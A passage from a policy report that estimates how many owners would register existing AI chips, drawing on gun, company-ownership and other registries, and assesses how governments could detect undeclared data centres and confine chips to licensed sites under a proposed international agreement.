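| Connecticut, December 2013 | About 50,000 weapons | 115,000 to 372,000 | Gun industry | 13–43% | Felony conviction |
| Illinois, January 2024 | About 29,000 owners | About 480,000 owners | Calculated from a national poll | 6% | Felony for repeat offences |
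| Pistol braces, May 2023 | 255,162 applications | 3–7 million, or 10–40 million | ATF, or Congress's research service | 0.6–8.5% | Ten years in prison |
| Company ownership, January 2025 | 14.5 million reports | 32.6 million companies | US Treasury | At most 44% | Two years in prison |

### Where the gun estimates come from

New York's count of registrations became public only after a lawsuit. The Trace's *Why the low turnout for New York's assault weapons registry* (2015) compares the count with an estimate by the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, that as many as a million New Yorkers owned weapons covered by the law. *N.Y. Data Reveals Futility of Gun Registration Laws* (2015), by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, uses a similar number for weapons instead of owners and gets a compliance rate of 4%. If the million refers to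 owners, the rate is closer to 2%, but nobody seems to have counted the total number of owners or weapons.

Compliance with Connecticut's gun registration law was either 13% or 43%, depending on how the number of covered rifles is estimated. State police received about 50,000 applications. *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons* (Haar, 2014) gives two estimates from a trade association. The first used national sales and manufacturing figures to estimate that the state had 1.2 million rifles in 2011, of which 372,000 took high-capacity magazines and so were probably covered. The second, more cautious estimate started from 460,000 background checks on rifle buyers over 15 years. About a quarter of rifles sold in that period were AR-15s, which suggests a total of 115,000 AR-15s. Both estimates ignore guns that owners had since sold or moved out of the state, and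 the second also leaves out private sales.

In Illinois the state police had no estimate of ownership of the banned weapons, according to The Illinoize's *69,000 Assault Weapons Registered by December 31*. News reports therefore divided the number of registrants by the state's 2.4 million licensed gun owners and got about 1%. That is far too low as a measure of compliance, because most gun owners don't have a banned weapon. NPR Illinois' *After Illinois banned assault weapons, rural gun owners registered very few* (2024) cites a national poll in which 20% of gun owners said they had an AR-15. If that held in Illinois, about 480,000 people should have registered, and 6% did. At the other extreme, a gun dealer quoted in NPR Illinois' *Most owners of assault-style weapons in Illinois appear not to have registered* (2024) would be "amazed" if the state had fewer than 10 million banned guns, or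 about four for every licensed owner.

The pistol-brace figures have a different weakness, which is that they divide an exact count of applications by rough estimates of the total. Bearing Arms' *Massive non-compliance with ATF's pistol brace rule* (2023) quotes the count from ATF's spokesman. In *Biden Brace Ban Sees Massive Non-Compliance, Drives Gun Group Signups*, the journalist Stephen Gutowski divided it by the two official estimates and got a range of 0.6% to 8%. *Cassidy Letter to ATF on Braced Pistols* (2026), by a US senator, repeats this range as the share "successfully registered", although it is based on applications.

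But registration was only one of the legal options. According to ATF's *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached “Stabilizing Braces”* (2026), owners could also fit a longer barrel, permanently remove the brace, hand in the gun or destroy it. An owner who threw the brace away obeyed the rule but still counts as a non-complier. Courts had also exempted the members of several gun-rights groups by the deadline. True compliance was therefore higher than 8.5% of ATF's lower estimate, but nobody knows by how much.

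A chip registry would have the same problem. If the university with 64 H100s sold them abroad or scrapped them before the deadline, they would still appear in Nvidia's sales records, and a regulator might count them as undeclared even though the university did not have to register them.

Even so, bad estimates probably don't fully explain the low rates for guns. In New Jersey, where the state's own attorney general made the estimate, owners complied for about 2,000 of 20,000 to 50,000 weapons, or 4% to 10%, according to a 1992 New York Times report quoted by NRA-ILA. In California, owners had registered about 7,000 of an estimated 300,000 weapons when a year-long window closed in 1990, according to The Trace. But the count at the first deadline can be a poor guide to a registry's eventual size. California's later grew to more than 145,000 weapons as the state widened its definition of assault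 weapons, and the Los Angeles Times' *Assault weapon registrations in California are up 43% under new law* (2018) reports another large rise.

Compliance was much higher in Canada. Its Firearms Act of 1995 eventually required owners to register ordinary rifles and shotguns as well as handguns, and they had registered roughly 6 million guns by the end of a grace period in mid-2003. The government had estimated that just under 8 million were in private hands, implying compliance of about three-quarters, although opponents thought there were about twice as many guns. Owners who failed to register could go to prison. They also needed a licence to buy ammunition, which made it inconvenient to stay out of the system. Parliament abolished the long-gun part of the registry in 2012 and ordered the records destroyed.

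Many people registered drones in the United States, but the available figures don't give a usable compliance rate. The Federal Aviation Administration gave people who already owned drones until February 2016 to register, with civil fines of up to $27,500 and up to three years in prison for refusing. Nearly 300,000 people registered in the first month, while the agency was refunding the $5 fee. The agency had expected Americans to buy about 1.6 million hobby drones in 2015. But one registration covered all of a person's drones, and the smallest toys were exempt, so dividing registrations by expected sales would give a poor estimate of how many owners complied.

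### Do organisations comply more often?

The Corporate Transparency Act is the largest test of whether organisations will register something that already exists. A company had to report each main owner's name, date of birth, address and identity document. The Treasury's financial-crime office, FinCEN, expected reports from 32.6 million companies in the first year, according to FileForms, a filing service. Two weeks after the original deadline, it had received just over 14.5 million reports, according to CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025).

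That is 44% of the companies expected to file, and the true rate was probably lower because some companies may have filed more than one report. Filing cost little. A lack of help is also unlikely to explain the low rate, since FinCEN had published more than 120 answers to common questions and handled 355,000 enquiries by the end of 2025, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026).

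However, most of the companies in this case were very small. The act exempted 23 kinds of organisation, including banks, insurers, tax-exempt bodies and large operating companies, because the government could already learn who controlled them. The 44% is therefore some guide to how a small business with two servers might behave, but it is almost no use for predicting what a large company such as Microsoft would do.

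Owners of radioactive devices are a closer match to an organisation that owns a few pieces of specialised equipment. American factories use sealed radioactive sources in gauges that measure thickness or the level of liquid in a tank. Many hold them under a general licence, which lets a company buy a device without applying for permission. Manufacturers report the buyers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a state regulator. When the commission checked a sample of users in the mid-1980s, about 15% could not account for all their devices. It also found that many users didn't know the rules applied to them. Since 2001 it has required holders of the riskier devices to register them every year or face civil penalties.

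That 15% is a share of users, so the share of devices missing could have been much smaller. It also doesn't measure refusal to register. But it shows that a regulator with the seller's list can still find gaps, because companies move, staff leave and people throw out old machines without checking what is inside. A university department could lose track of a server in the same way.

Large companies declare sensitive activities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans such weapons. Chemical manufacturers report listed substances above set quantities to their own government, which passes the reports to an international body that can inspect the plants. Thousands of sites have been declared, but the compliance rate is unknown because there is no independent count of how many should be. Penalties for companies depend on each country's law.

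Governments themselves can miss the treaty's deadlines. The United States owed its first industry declaration in 1997 but delivered it only in 2000, largely because Congress had not passed the law needed to collect the information. The MIRI draft agreement sets a 120-day deadline, so a country without such a law could be in breach even if no chip owner had refused to cooperate.

### What separates high compliance from low?

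Severe penalties aren't enough to make most owners register. Violating the federal firearms law that covered braced pistols carries up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to DCReport's *New Rule Requires Registration of Pistol Stabilizing Braces* (2023). New York threatened up to four years, according to America's 1st Freedom's *New York gun owners defy SAFE Act*. Both had lower registration rates than the company-ownership law, which threatened two years. The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of punishment, but a longer sentence gives gun owners little more reason to register if they expect never to be caught.

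The arithmetic is similar for a chip owner who considers only money. With a fine of $100,000 and the university's registration costs of about $3,000 a year, registering is cheaper on average only if the chance of being caught in any given year is above 3%.

Gun owners had good reason to think that their chance of being caught was lower. More than 80 Illinois sheriffs said they would not enforce their state's law, according to NPR Illinois. Even the sheriff of Cook County, who supported the law, said his officers could find an unregistered gun only by searching a home or car on suspicion of a crime. PolitiFact's *Most SAFE Act arrests have been in New York City* examined a claim that some New York counties had made a single arrest under the SAFE Act in four years. In Connecticut Public's *New Gun Law Poses New Questions About Those Who Break It* (2014), Mike Lawlor, the state's criminal justice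 official, said Connecticut had no plans to search for unregistered guns and didn't know how many there were.

Governments can combine lists to help find owners who haven't registered. Illinois police who look up a gun licence now see whether its holder has filed a declaration (Illinois State Police, *PICA Affidavit Endorsement Added to FOID Status Response*, 2023), but the lack of one doesn't show that the holder has anything to declare. Connecticut had a more useful list, of people who had passed background checks to buy rifles, and Lawlor suggested to Haar that the state could write to those who hadn't registered. A chip regulator could start by sending similar letters to the buyers named in manufacturers' and distributors' invoices. If a letter listed the serial numbers of the buyer's chips, the buyer would know that the regulator would notice if it didn't respond. Letters would work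 less well for resold chips, because they would go to the buyer on the invoice rather than the current owner.

Owners also register when they would otherwise lose something useful. Joel Cramer, a Connecticut gun dealer who thought the law pointless, registered his guns anyway because he could not otherwise take them to a shooting range. "I've got a $600 toy sitting in the closet doing nothing," he told Connecticut Public. An unregistered H100 remains useful to its owner, because it computes just as well in a locked basement and the owner can use it from anywhere.

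A government would have to create the dependence for chips. It could require a registration number before a data centre rents out space, an insurer covers the servers or a manufacturer honours a repair contract. Research funders might be especially effective with universities. American federal grant rules already require recipients to keep records of equipment bought with the money and to check it physically at least every two years. If the university bought its eight servers with grant money, it should already have a list of them, and a funder could ask for proof of registration with the next application.

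Fear of confiscation is harder to measure because it overlaps with plain opposition to the law. GBH's *Flouting the law, some New Yorkers won't register guns* (2015) reports that critics saw registration as the first step towards losing their guns, but the owner GBH interviewed said only that he saw no need to register and didn't pay attention. In Hudson Valley One's *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (2016), Paloma Capanna, the lawyer who sued for New York's registration figures, attributed them to refusal, not ignorance. She represented an opponent of the law, but her explanation also fits the organised defiance elsewhere. An Illinois bill described in ISACo's *Assault Weapons* (2026) would order the police to destroy owners' declarations if a final court ruling struck down the ban, and chip owners might welcome a similar guarantee.

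Late or confusing rules also keep people away. Illinois opened its registration website in October 2023 for a deadline at the end of December, but didn't formally adopt the detailed rules until two weeks after the deadline. More than 6,000 people registered in January, which suggests that some had just been slow. Others stayed away because registering late meant admitting to an offence. "You'd basically be saying you have an illegal weapon," a dealer told NPR Illinois. A government that wants late registrations should promise not to punish people for coming forward.

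ATF now concedes that owners would have struggled to tell whether the brace rule covered their guns. A list of chip models would avoid most of that confusion, because owners can tell whether they have an H100. A threshold based on clusters, like the one in the MIRI draft, would cause some of the same confusion, because owners would have to work out which of their servers count together.

### What happens when the courts step in?

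Legal challenges disrupted several of these schemes. A federal appeals court issued its first order against the pistol-brace rule on 23 May 2023, eight days before the registration deadline. The order protected only the plaintiffs, but judges soon extended similar protection to members of national gun-rights groups. One of these groups gained about 20,000 members in roughly a week, according to Gutowski. A court blocked the rule nationwide that November, and another struck it down in June 2024. ATF says it never actively enforced the rule.

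Some applicants were still waiting for a decision in late 2025, when ATF gave them until 10 November to withdraw their applications. They had filled in federal forms and waited more than two years to comply with a rule that no longer existed, while owners who ignored it faced no consequences. Owners who remember this will probably wait before registering next time.

By contrast, companies kept filing ownership reports after a court suspended the ownership law on 3 December 2024, four weeks before the deadline. They filed nearly 4.5 million between that day and 16 January, almost a third of the total by then. Many may have feared that the duty would return at short notice, and filing was cheap. The duty did return in February, but in March the Treasury announced that it would not penalise American companies, and then exempted them altogether. By the end of 2025 the total had risen only to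 a little over 16 million, including about 15,000 reports from the foreign companies still covered, according to the Treasury's Office of Inspector General.

A court struck down the drone registration rule for hobbyists in May 2017, and Congress restored it that December. A chip registry based on a clear act of Congress would be safer from court challenges than one that an agency derived from an older law, though the company-ownership case shows that a new administration that dislikes a statute can still exempt most of those it covers.

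Court orders are even riskier for a chip registry because ownership is so concentrated. If a trade association that included the five largest American owners won an order protecting its members, as the gun groups did, the order could remove about 71% of the world's AI computing power from the registry at once.

### Would chip owners behave like gun owners?

Most AI chips already in use belong to companies that would find it difficult to hide many of them. These companies buy chips by the thousand, record them as assets, borrow against them and submit their accounts to auditors. A false declaration would need the cooperation of several departments, and any employee involved could report it. The company would risk losing its supply of new chips, and its executives would risk prison, to hide chips that it could register and keep using.

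These are good reasons to expect high compliance from large owners, but they don't show whether it would be 95% or 99.9%. Honest companies will miss some chips in storage or under repair. A company might also refuse openly and take the government to court. Under a treaty, the incentives could reverse, because a government might order its largest companies to leave chips off the list and then protect those companies from the consequences.

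The rest of the chips belong to many small owners. Universities and ordinary businesses have less reason than gun owners to see registration as an attack on their rights, and would probably respond to letters and reminders. The main risk is that they won't know they have to register, or won't make anyone responsible for doing it. Individuals who own a few used servers may behave more like drone hobbyists.

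Almost no one who holds smuggled chips will register them voluntarily, because doing so would mean admitting to an offence. Convergence Analysis expected that a chip registry would probably reduce smuggling immediately. This is plausible for future sales, where a missing transfer report would raise questions, but a new duty to register can do little about chips that smugglers have already delivered.

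### Two groups of owners

Suppose large owners hold 90% of the world's AI computing capacity and register 98% of it, while small owners hold the other 10% and register 30%. The share of capacity in the registry is then:

coverage = (0.90 × 0.98) + (0.10 × 0.30) = 0.882 + 0.030 = 91.2%

Small owners hold a tenth of the capacity but account for about four-fifths of what is missing from the registry, or 7 of the 8.8 percentage points. Large owners account for the other 1.8 points.

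All three inputs are assumptions. The 90% is a little higher than the share Epoch AI has traced to large American and Chinese companies, about 83%, but some of the remaining owners are also large. The 30% for small owners roughly matches what the smuggling estimate and the company-ownership result give when combined. Epoch's central estimate of smuggled chips equals about 3.3% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. If those chips are a third of what small owners hold and none are registered, while owners of the other two-thirds comply at 44–45%, the average is about 30%.

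The table varies the assumptions and applies them to the extrapolated stock of 54 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

| Large owners register | Small owners' share of capacity | Small owners register | Coverage | Missing (million H100-equivalents) | Small owners' part of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10% | 30% | 91.2% | 4.8 | 80% |
| 98% | 10% | 5%, as with guns | 88.7% | 6.1 | 84% |
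| 98% | 10% | 44%, as with companies | 92.6% | 4.0 | 76% |
| 98% | 17% | 30% | 86.4% | 7.3 | 88% |
| 90% | 10% | 30% | 84.0% | 8.6 | 44% |

The dispute over how many gun owners complied has fairly little effect on coverage, because raising small owners' compliance rate from 5% to 44% adds only about four points. Lowering large owners' rate from 98% to 90% reduces coverage by more than seven points. If their rate fell below about 92%, large owners would account for more of the unregistered capacity than small owners would.

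A rate of 98% could also mean either that fifty equal owners each forgot to declare 2% of their chips, or that 49 declared everything and one declared nothing. Real owners' holdings are far from equal. If Google, which has about a quarter of the world's capacity, refused to register, coverage would fall to about 67% even if everyone else behaved as in the first row.

Lawmakers could make the compliance rate look better by exempting small owners. In the first row, the rate would rise from 91.2% to 98% because the exempt chips would no longer count among those that must be registered. But the registry would then contain only 88.2% of the installed base, so a regulator who reports compliance should also report coverage.

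Small owners' undeclared chips are also less useful for training a large model, as long as they stay scattered. In the first row, large owners fail to declare about 970,000 H100-equivalents. That is far less than the 3.8 million that small owners fail to declare, but it could include whole clusters that are already wired together, and it would be enough for nine clusters of 100,000 H100s. Raising large owners' declaration rate from 98% to 99% would bring in about 490,000 of the missing H100-equivalents. To get as many from small owners, the government would have to raise their declaration rate from 30% to 39%, which could mean persuading thousands more owners to come forward.

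## Could undeclared chips be found?

Governments could probably find most large undeclared clusters but would miss many small ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs enough power and cooling to stand out in satellite images. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings, so finding them depends mostly on sales records, informants and police work.

### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

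Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks. Governments have to stop chips in monitored facilities from doing prohibited work, make sure new chips go only to monitored facilities, and find existing chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as dangerous AI needs less computing power, the search for undeclared chips fails first.

Monitoring known facilities gets more expensive as more owners have enough chips to break the rules. But inspectors can watch each chip, and if they can't tell what a facility is computing, they can cut its power. New chips come from a handful of factories, which governments could halt if they lost track of the output. A secret factory might become feasible one day, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be easier to find than the data centres inspectors would be looking for by then.

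There is no such fallback for undeclared chips, because nobody can switch off a cluster they haven't found. As the size of cluster that matters falls, each site becomes harder to recognise and more buildings could contain one. The comparison makes the other two tasks look easier than they are, because Koopmanschap and Barten leave out the legal and commercial obstacles to shutting down data centres and factories, but governments at least know where those facilities are.

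If governments controlled all new chips, they would need to find the hidden ones only once. Owners couldn't replace hidden chips that broke, so their number would shrink over time.

### What gives a data centre away?

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a big cluster needs a big power supply and cooling plant. The table combines the signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe with what Scher and colleagues add about the largest sites.

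| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Ordinary sites with similar demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Aluminium smelters, desalination plants |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
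| 100 | About 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

The largest sites are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that one Nebraska data centre holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and supplies them with 237 MW. Scher and colleagues note that the transmission lines for such sites are visible even in public satellite images. They suggest inspecting other places that use this much power, including every aluminium smelter, in case somebody has converted one into a data centre.

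At 10,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling is the best clue. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of tall towers beside a small building is unusual. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital. About 3% of American commercial buildings, or roughly 180,000, have central chillers. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning units like those on about 2.5 million buildings. The university's 64 H100s need even less cooling.

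Electricity records can help because a data centre's demand hardly changes between day and night. But the same is true of many factories, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A utility would know it had a 10 MW customer without knowing whether the customer was running AI chips.

The number of candidate sites also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 MW. Visiting all those above 0.1 MW would take years, and that group includes only places already recognised as data centres.

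Large projects also leave more paperwork and involve more people who might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking suppliers of other specialised data-centre components for their records, and checking that new data centres have no hidden rooms. Small sites need fewer permits, suppliers and staff. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters*, says some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together provide significant computing power.

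Unlike most of these methods, satellites can be used without the other country's permission. Aircraft need access to its airspace, and getting electricity records requires its utilities to cooperate. Ground sensors can detect vibrations from cooling equipment, but someone has to place them near a site that is already suspected.

### How reliable is the 10 MW limit?

The claim that detection weakens sharply below 10 MW rests largely on one piece of open research. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

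Four misses are too few to show where detection fails. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the result doesn't establish the smallest detectable size, and that more effort or intelligence agencies' methods might reveal smaller sites. Their evidence about cooling equipment gives a separate reason to expect detectability to change somewhere around 5 to 10 MW, because cooling towers become economic only at about that scale.

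Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. If a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings, inspectors would have about 5,900 false leads to check.

The number of chips that fit below 10 MW is also rising. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. A limit based on what satellites can see should therefore be set in megawatts.

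All these estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten think governments couldn't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They say they have not investigated concealment in depth, so this range is very uncertain. They put the untraced part of the world's stock at around a million chips, which gives only a loose upper bound.

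Small sites matter more if developers can train a model across several of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. It therefore recommends following the chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. For chips already sold, this works only up to the last recorded sale.

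### Which methods suit which clusters?

Scher and colleagues rate how useful 11 methods would be for finding clusters of different sizes. The table gives their ratings for a government searching its own country. "High" means very useful, and "some" means somewhat useful but not to be relied on.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | High | High | High | High | High |
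| Supply-chain records | High | High | High | Some | Some |
| Inspections | High | High | High | High | Some |
| Intelligence sources and interviews | High | High | High | High | Some |
| Satellites and aircraft | High | High | Some | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Some | Some | – | – | – |
| Whistleblower programmes | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Black-market monitoring | – | – | Some | High | High |
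| Payments and storage offers | – | – | Some | High | High |
| Sting operations | – | – | – | High | High |
| Firmware tracking | – | – | – | Some | Some |

Records and inspections work well for large clusters because there are few of them and their owners usually buy through known suppliers. Small clusters can change hands informally, so Scher and colleagues would have police pose as buyers or sellers and watch repair shops, where smuggled chips may turn up. Payments encourage owners to come forward themselves. None of the methods is rated even "some" for finding a single chip, and the draft agreement doesn't try to register single chips.

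The ratings change when one country checks another. Stings are no longer an option, since sending undercover police abroad would violate the other country's sovereignty. Supply-chain records become very useful at every size, because even a secret government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. The rating for whistleblowers also rises to "high", as they may know things that foreign inspectors could not learn otherwise.

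Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring every cluster above 100 H100-equivalents within 100 days, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten describe detection as intractable at that size. The estimates differ partly because Scher and colleagues include clusters that owners declare and assume governments badly want the agreement to work, while Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether anyone could find the sites that remain undeclared. Neither team has tested its methods on hidden clusters, and the ratings in both papers are judgements. The 100-day target looks too optimistic for owners who have decided not to cooperate, especially if they bought their chips second-hand.

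### Paying people to report

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a US bill, would pay people who report illegal chip exports. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a whistleblower whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report, and employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawfully reporting a violation.

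The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026, as the Congressional Record shows. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a House version by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but there is no sign that the full House has voted on either version. The bill isn't among the three chip measures that Eastland lists as cleared for the annual defence bill in December. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

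Insiders are most likely to expose large sites. If *N* people know about undeclared chips and each has an independent chance *r* of reporting them in a given year, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

If *r* is 1%, the chance of disclosure is about 5% when five people know and 87% when 200 do. The independence assumption probably makes the 87% too high, because colleagues may share loyalties and a government can choose people for their discretion. Scher and colleagues think that even carefully compartmentalised state projects would involve enough people to create a risk of disclosure.

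The reward would vary widely. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that the bureau imposed $108 million in civil penalties through 53 actions in the 2025 fiscal year. One company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of that, so the other 52 actions averaged about $250,000. A whistleblower would get $9.5 million to $28.5 million from a case like Cadence's, but only $25,000 to $75,000 from an average one, which may not be worth risking a career for. If a smuggler has no assets that American authorities can reach, there may be no fine to share. The bill covers only export violations, so it wouldn't reward somebody for reporting a company that failed to register its chips at home.

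More reports will help only if somebody can investigate them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that its investigators already had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The administration has asked for 370 more enforcement staff. The US tax authority's reward programme also has a backlog. It pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the money recovered in large cases, but Mondaq's *IRS Whistleblower Program Reform* says that they wait 11 years on average and that the delays have discouraged people from reporting. After 11 years, most reported chips would probably be out of service.

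### When does it pay to hide chips?

Suppose a small company has 32 H100s in four servers. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the company's chips are worth about $1 million. If a regulator finds them unregistered, assume that it seizes them and imposes a $500,000 fine. The company's expected cost is then:

expected yearly cost of hiding = yearly chance of being caught × (fine + value of the chips)

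With a 1% chance of being caught, hiding costs $15,000 a year on average. If registering costs only $3,000 a year in paperwork, the company should register whenever the chance of being caught is above 0.2%. But if registered chips must also move to a licensed data centre, at an extra cost of $60,000 a year, hiding is cheaper unless that chance is above 4.2%. Stricter rules for registered chips therefore require a much better search for unregistered ones. A larger fine would also help, but only up to the amount the company could pay.

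If the chips were smuggled, the company would lose them by registering. Even if an amnesty waived the fine, registering would cost $1 million, so hiding would be cheaper unless the company had at least a two-thirds chance of eventually being caught. Over four years, that works out to about a 24% chance of being caught each year, ignoring the chips' falling value. Without an amnesty, registering would cost as much as being caught, so no fine, however large, would make registering cheaper than hiding.

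Random inspections are unlikely to produce such high probabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out 1,786 checks on goods after export in the 2025 fiscal year. If it had spent all of them on random visits to the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, each would have had a 6% to 18% chance of a visit. The real chance would be lower, because those checks cover every kind of controlled export. The company's four servers also draw only about 0.04 MW, so they wouldn't be counted among those data centres.

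A small owner named on a distributor's invoice is much more likely to be found than one who bought from a dealer who kept no records. Owners know which group they are in, so those who hide will tend to be the hardest to find.

The calculation doesn't apply to a government that hides its own chips, because it won't fine itself. Other countries' reactions, such as sanctions or leaving the treaty, might deter it. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers detection but leaves open what response would be strong enough.

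## Could existing chips be confined to licensed or inspected data centres?

Governments could probably confine most of the world's AI computing capacity without moving any chips, because most of it is already in large data centres that regulators could license. Small holdings are harder to confine because many would have to be moved. Keeping a chip in an inspected building doesn't show what it is computing, and an H100 has no built-in way to prove this to a rival government's satisfaction.

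### Three forms of confinement

Site licensing leaves the chips where they are. A data centre's operator needs a licence to run them, and gets one by letting inspectors in, installing cameras and reporting changes to its equipment. This suits a company with 50,000 chips in one building, but a university with 64 H100s would have to turn the room that houses them into a secure site.

Under relocation, the university's eight servers would go to an approved data centre. The university would still own them and pay for space and power, and its researchers would log in remotely.

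A stricter option, cloud-only access, would let old chips run only for cloud providers that check who their customers are and how much computing they use. The university could lease its servers to such a provider and become one of its customers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that cloud providers could be trusted intermediaries for domestic regulation, but that rival states may not all trust the same one. Customer checks could also miss someone who split a training run across ten providers, because each would see only a tenth of it, so the providers would have to report to a common regulator.

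*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and promote cloud access instead. That would slow growth in the number of small owners but wouldn't affect the chips they already have.

### What the MIRI draft would require

The fullest plan is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which combines site licensing with relocation. Article V would give each member country 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored facility. The agreement might, for example, require that inspectors can reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A country couldn't keep its chips at more sites than inspectors can monitor, and the international technical body could order it to consolidate them further.

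Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually keep their chips, which would remain privately owned, once they had added physical security and equipment that reveals tampering. Chips in clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move. The draft sets no default for sizes in between, but chips would have to leave any site that inspectors couldn't secure or monitor. Scher and colleagues don't think remote access would be too burdensome, since cloud customers already work this way.

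Under the schedule in Appendix D, monitoring would begin on day 1 at every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. Clusters above 1,000 would follow by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest by year 2. To meet the first deadline, governments would need to locate the large clusters, train staff and have buildings ready for relocated chips before the agreement took effect.

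The two timetables conflict for small owners. Article V would require the university's 64 H100s to be in a declared facility within 120 days, but Appendix D allows up to two years to register a cluster of that size. A country that followed the appendix could breach the article for 20 months. Separate deadlines for declaring, securing and moving a cluster would avoid the conflict. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that moving chips could take longer than finding them, because the receiving sites may need new capacity.

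### Why 16 chips?

The limit comes from how long a small cluster would need for a forbidden training run. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval above 10^22. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its speed in 16-bit. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run gets half of that peak:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

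At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or two years. The university's 64 chips would need six months for 10^24. (The earlier figure of 15 months assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 40% of peak speed.)

An owner with 16 unmonitored H100s could therefore pass the approval threshold in a week, but would probably find a two-year run impractical. However, the draft sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement, which 16 H100s would reach in 73 days. Anyone can download many capable models, so a small owner could more realistically break the rules by modifying one of these than by training a new model.

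The limit would also have to fall if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain each year, at which rate 1.8 H100s could do as much after two years as 16 could at the start. Two years is also when authorities are supposed to finish registering clusters of 16. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Confinement alone would have to reach ever smaller owners, which is the main reason the draft restricts AI research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues think a limit of eight might become necessary, which would exempt only a single ordinary H100 server.

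### Most chips before most clusters

Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most of the chips quickly and most of the clusters much later. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold much of the total, and fit it to data on AI supercomputers. If the smallest cluster has 16 chips and *α* describes how quickly large clusters become rare (*α* must be above 1), then for any size *x*:

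share of clusters larger than *x* = (16 ÷ *x*)^*α*

share of chips in those clusters = (16 ÷ *x*)^(*α* − 1)

The table uses an *α* of 1.1, chosen for illustration.

| Deadline | Clusters covered | Share of clusters | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | 0.08% | 53% |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 1% | 66% |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 13% | 83% |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 100% | 100% |

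The pattern is plausible, but the numbers are sensitive to *α*. If *α* is 1.2, the share of chips covered on day 1 falls from 53% to 28%. Supercomputer data also provide little information about clusters of 16 to 100 chips, so the curve is extrapolated in that range.

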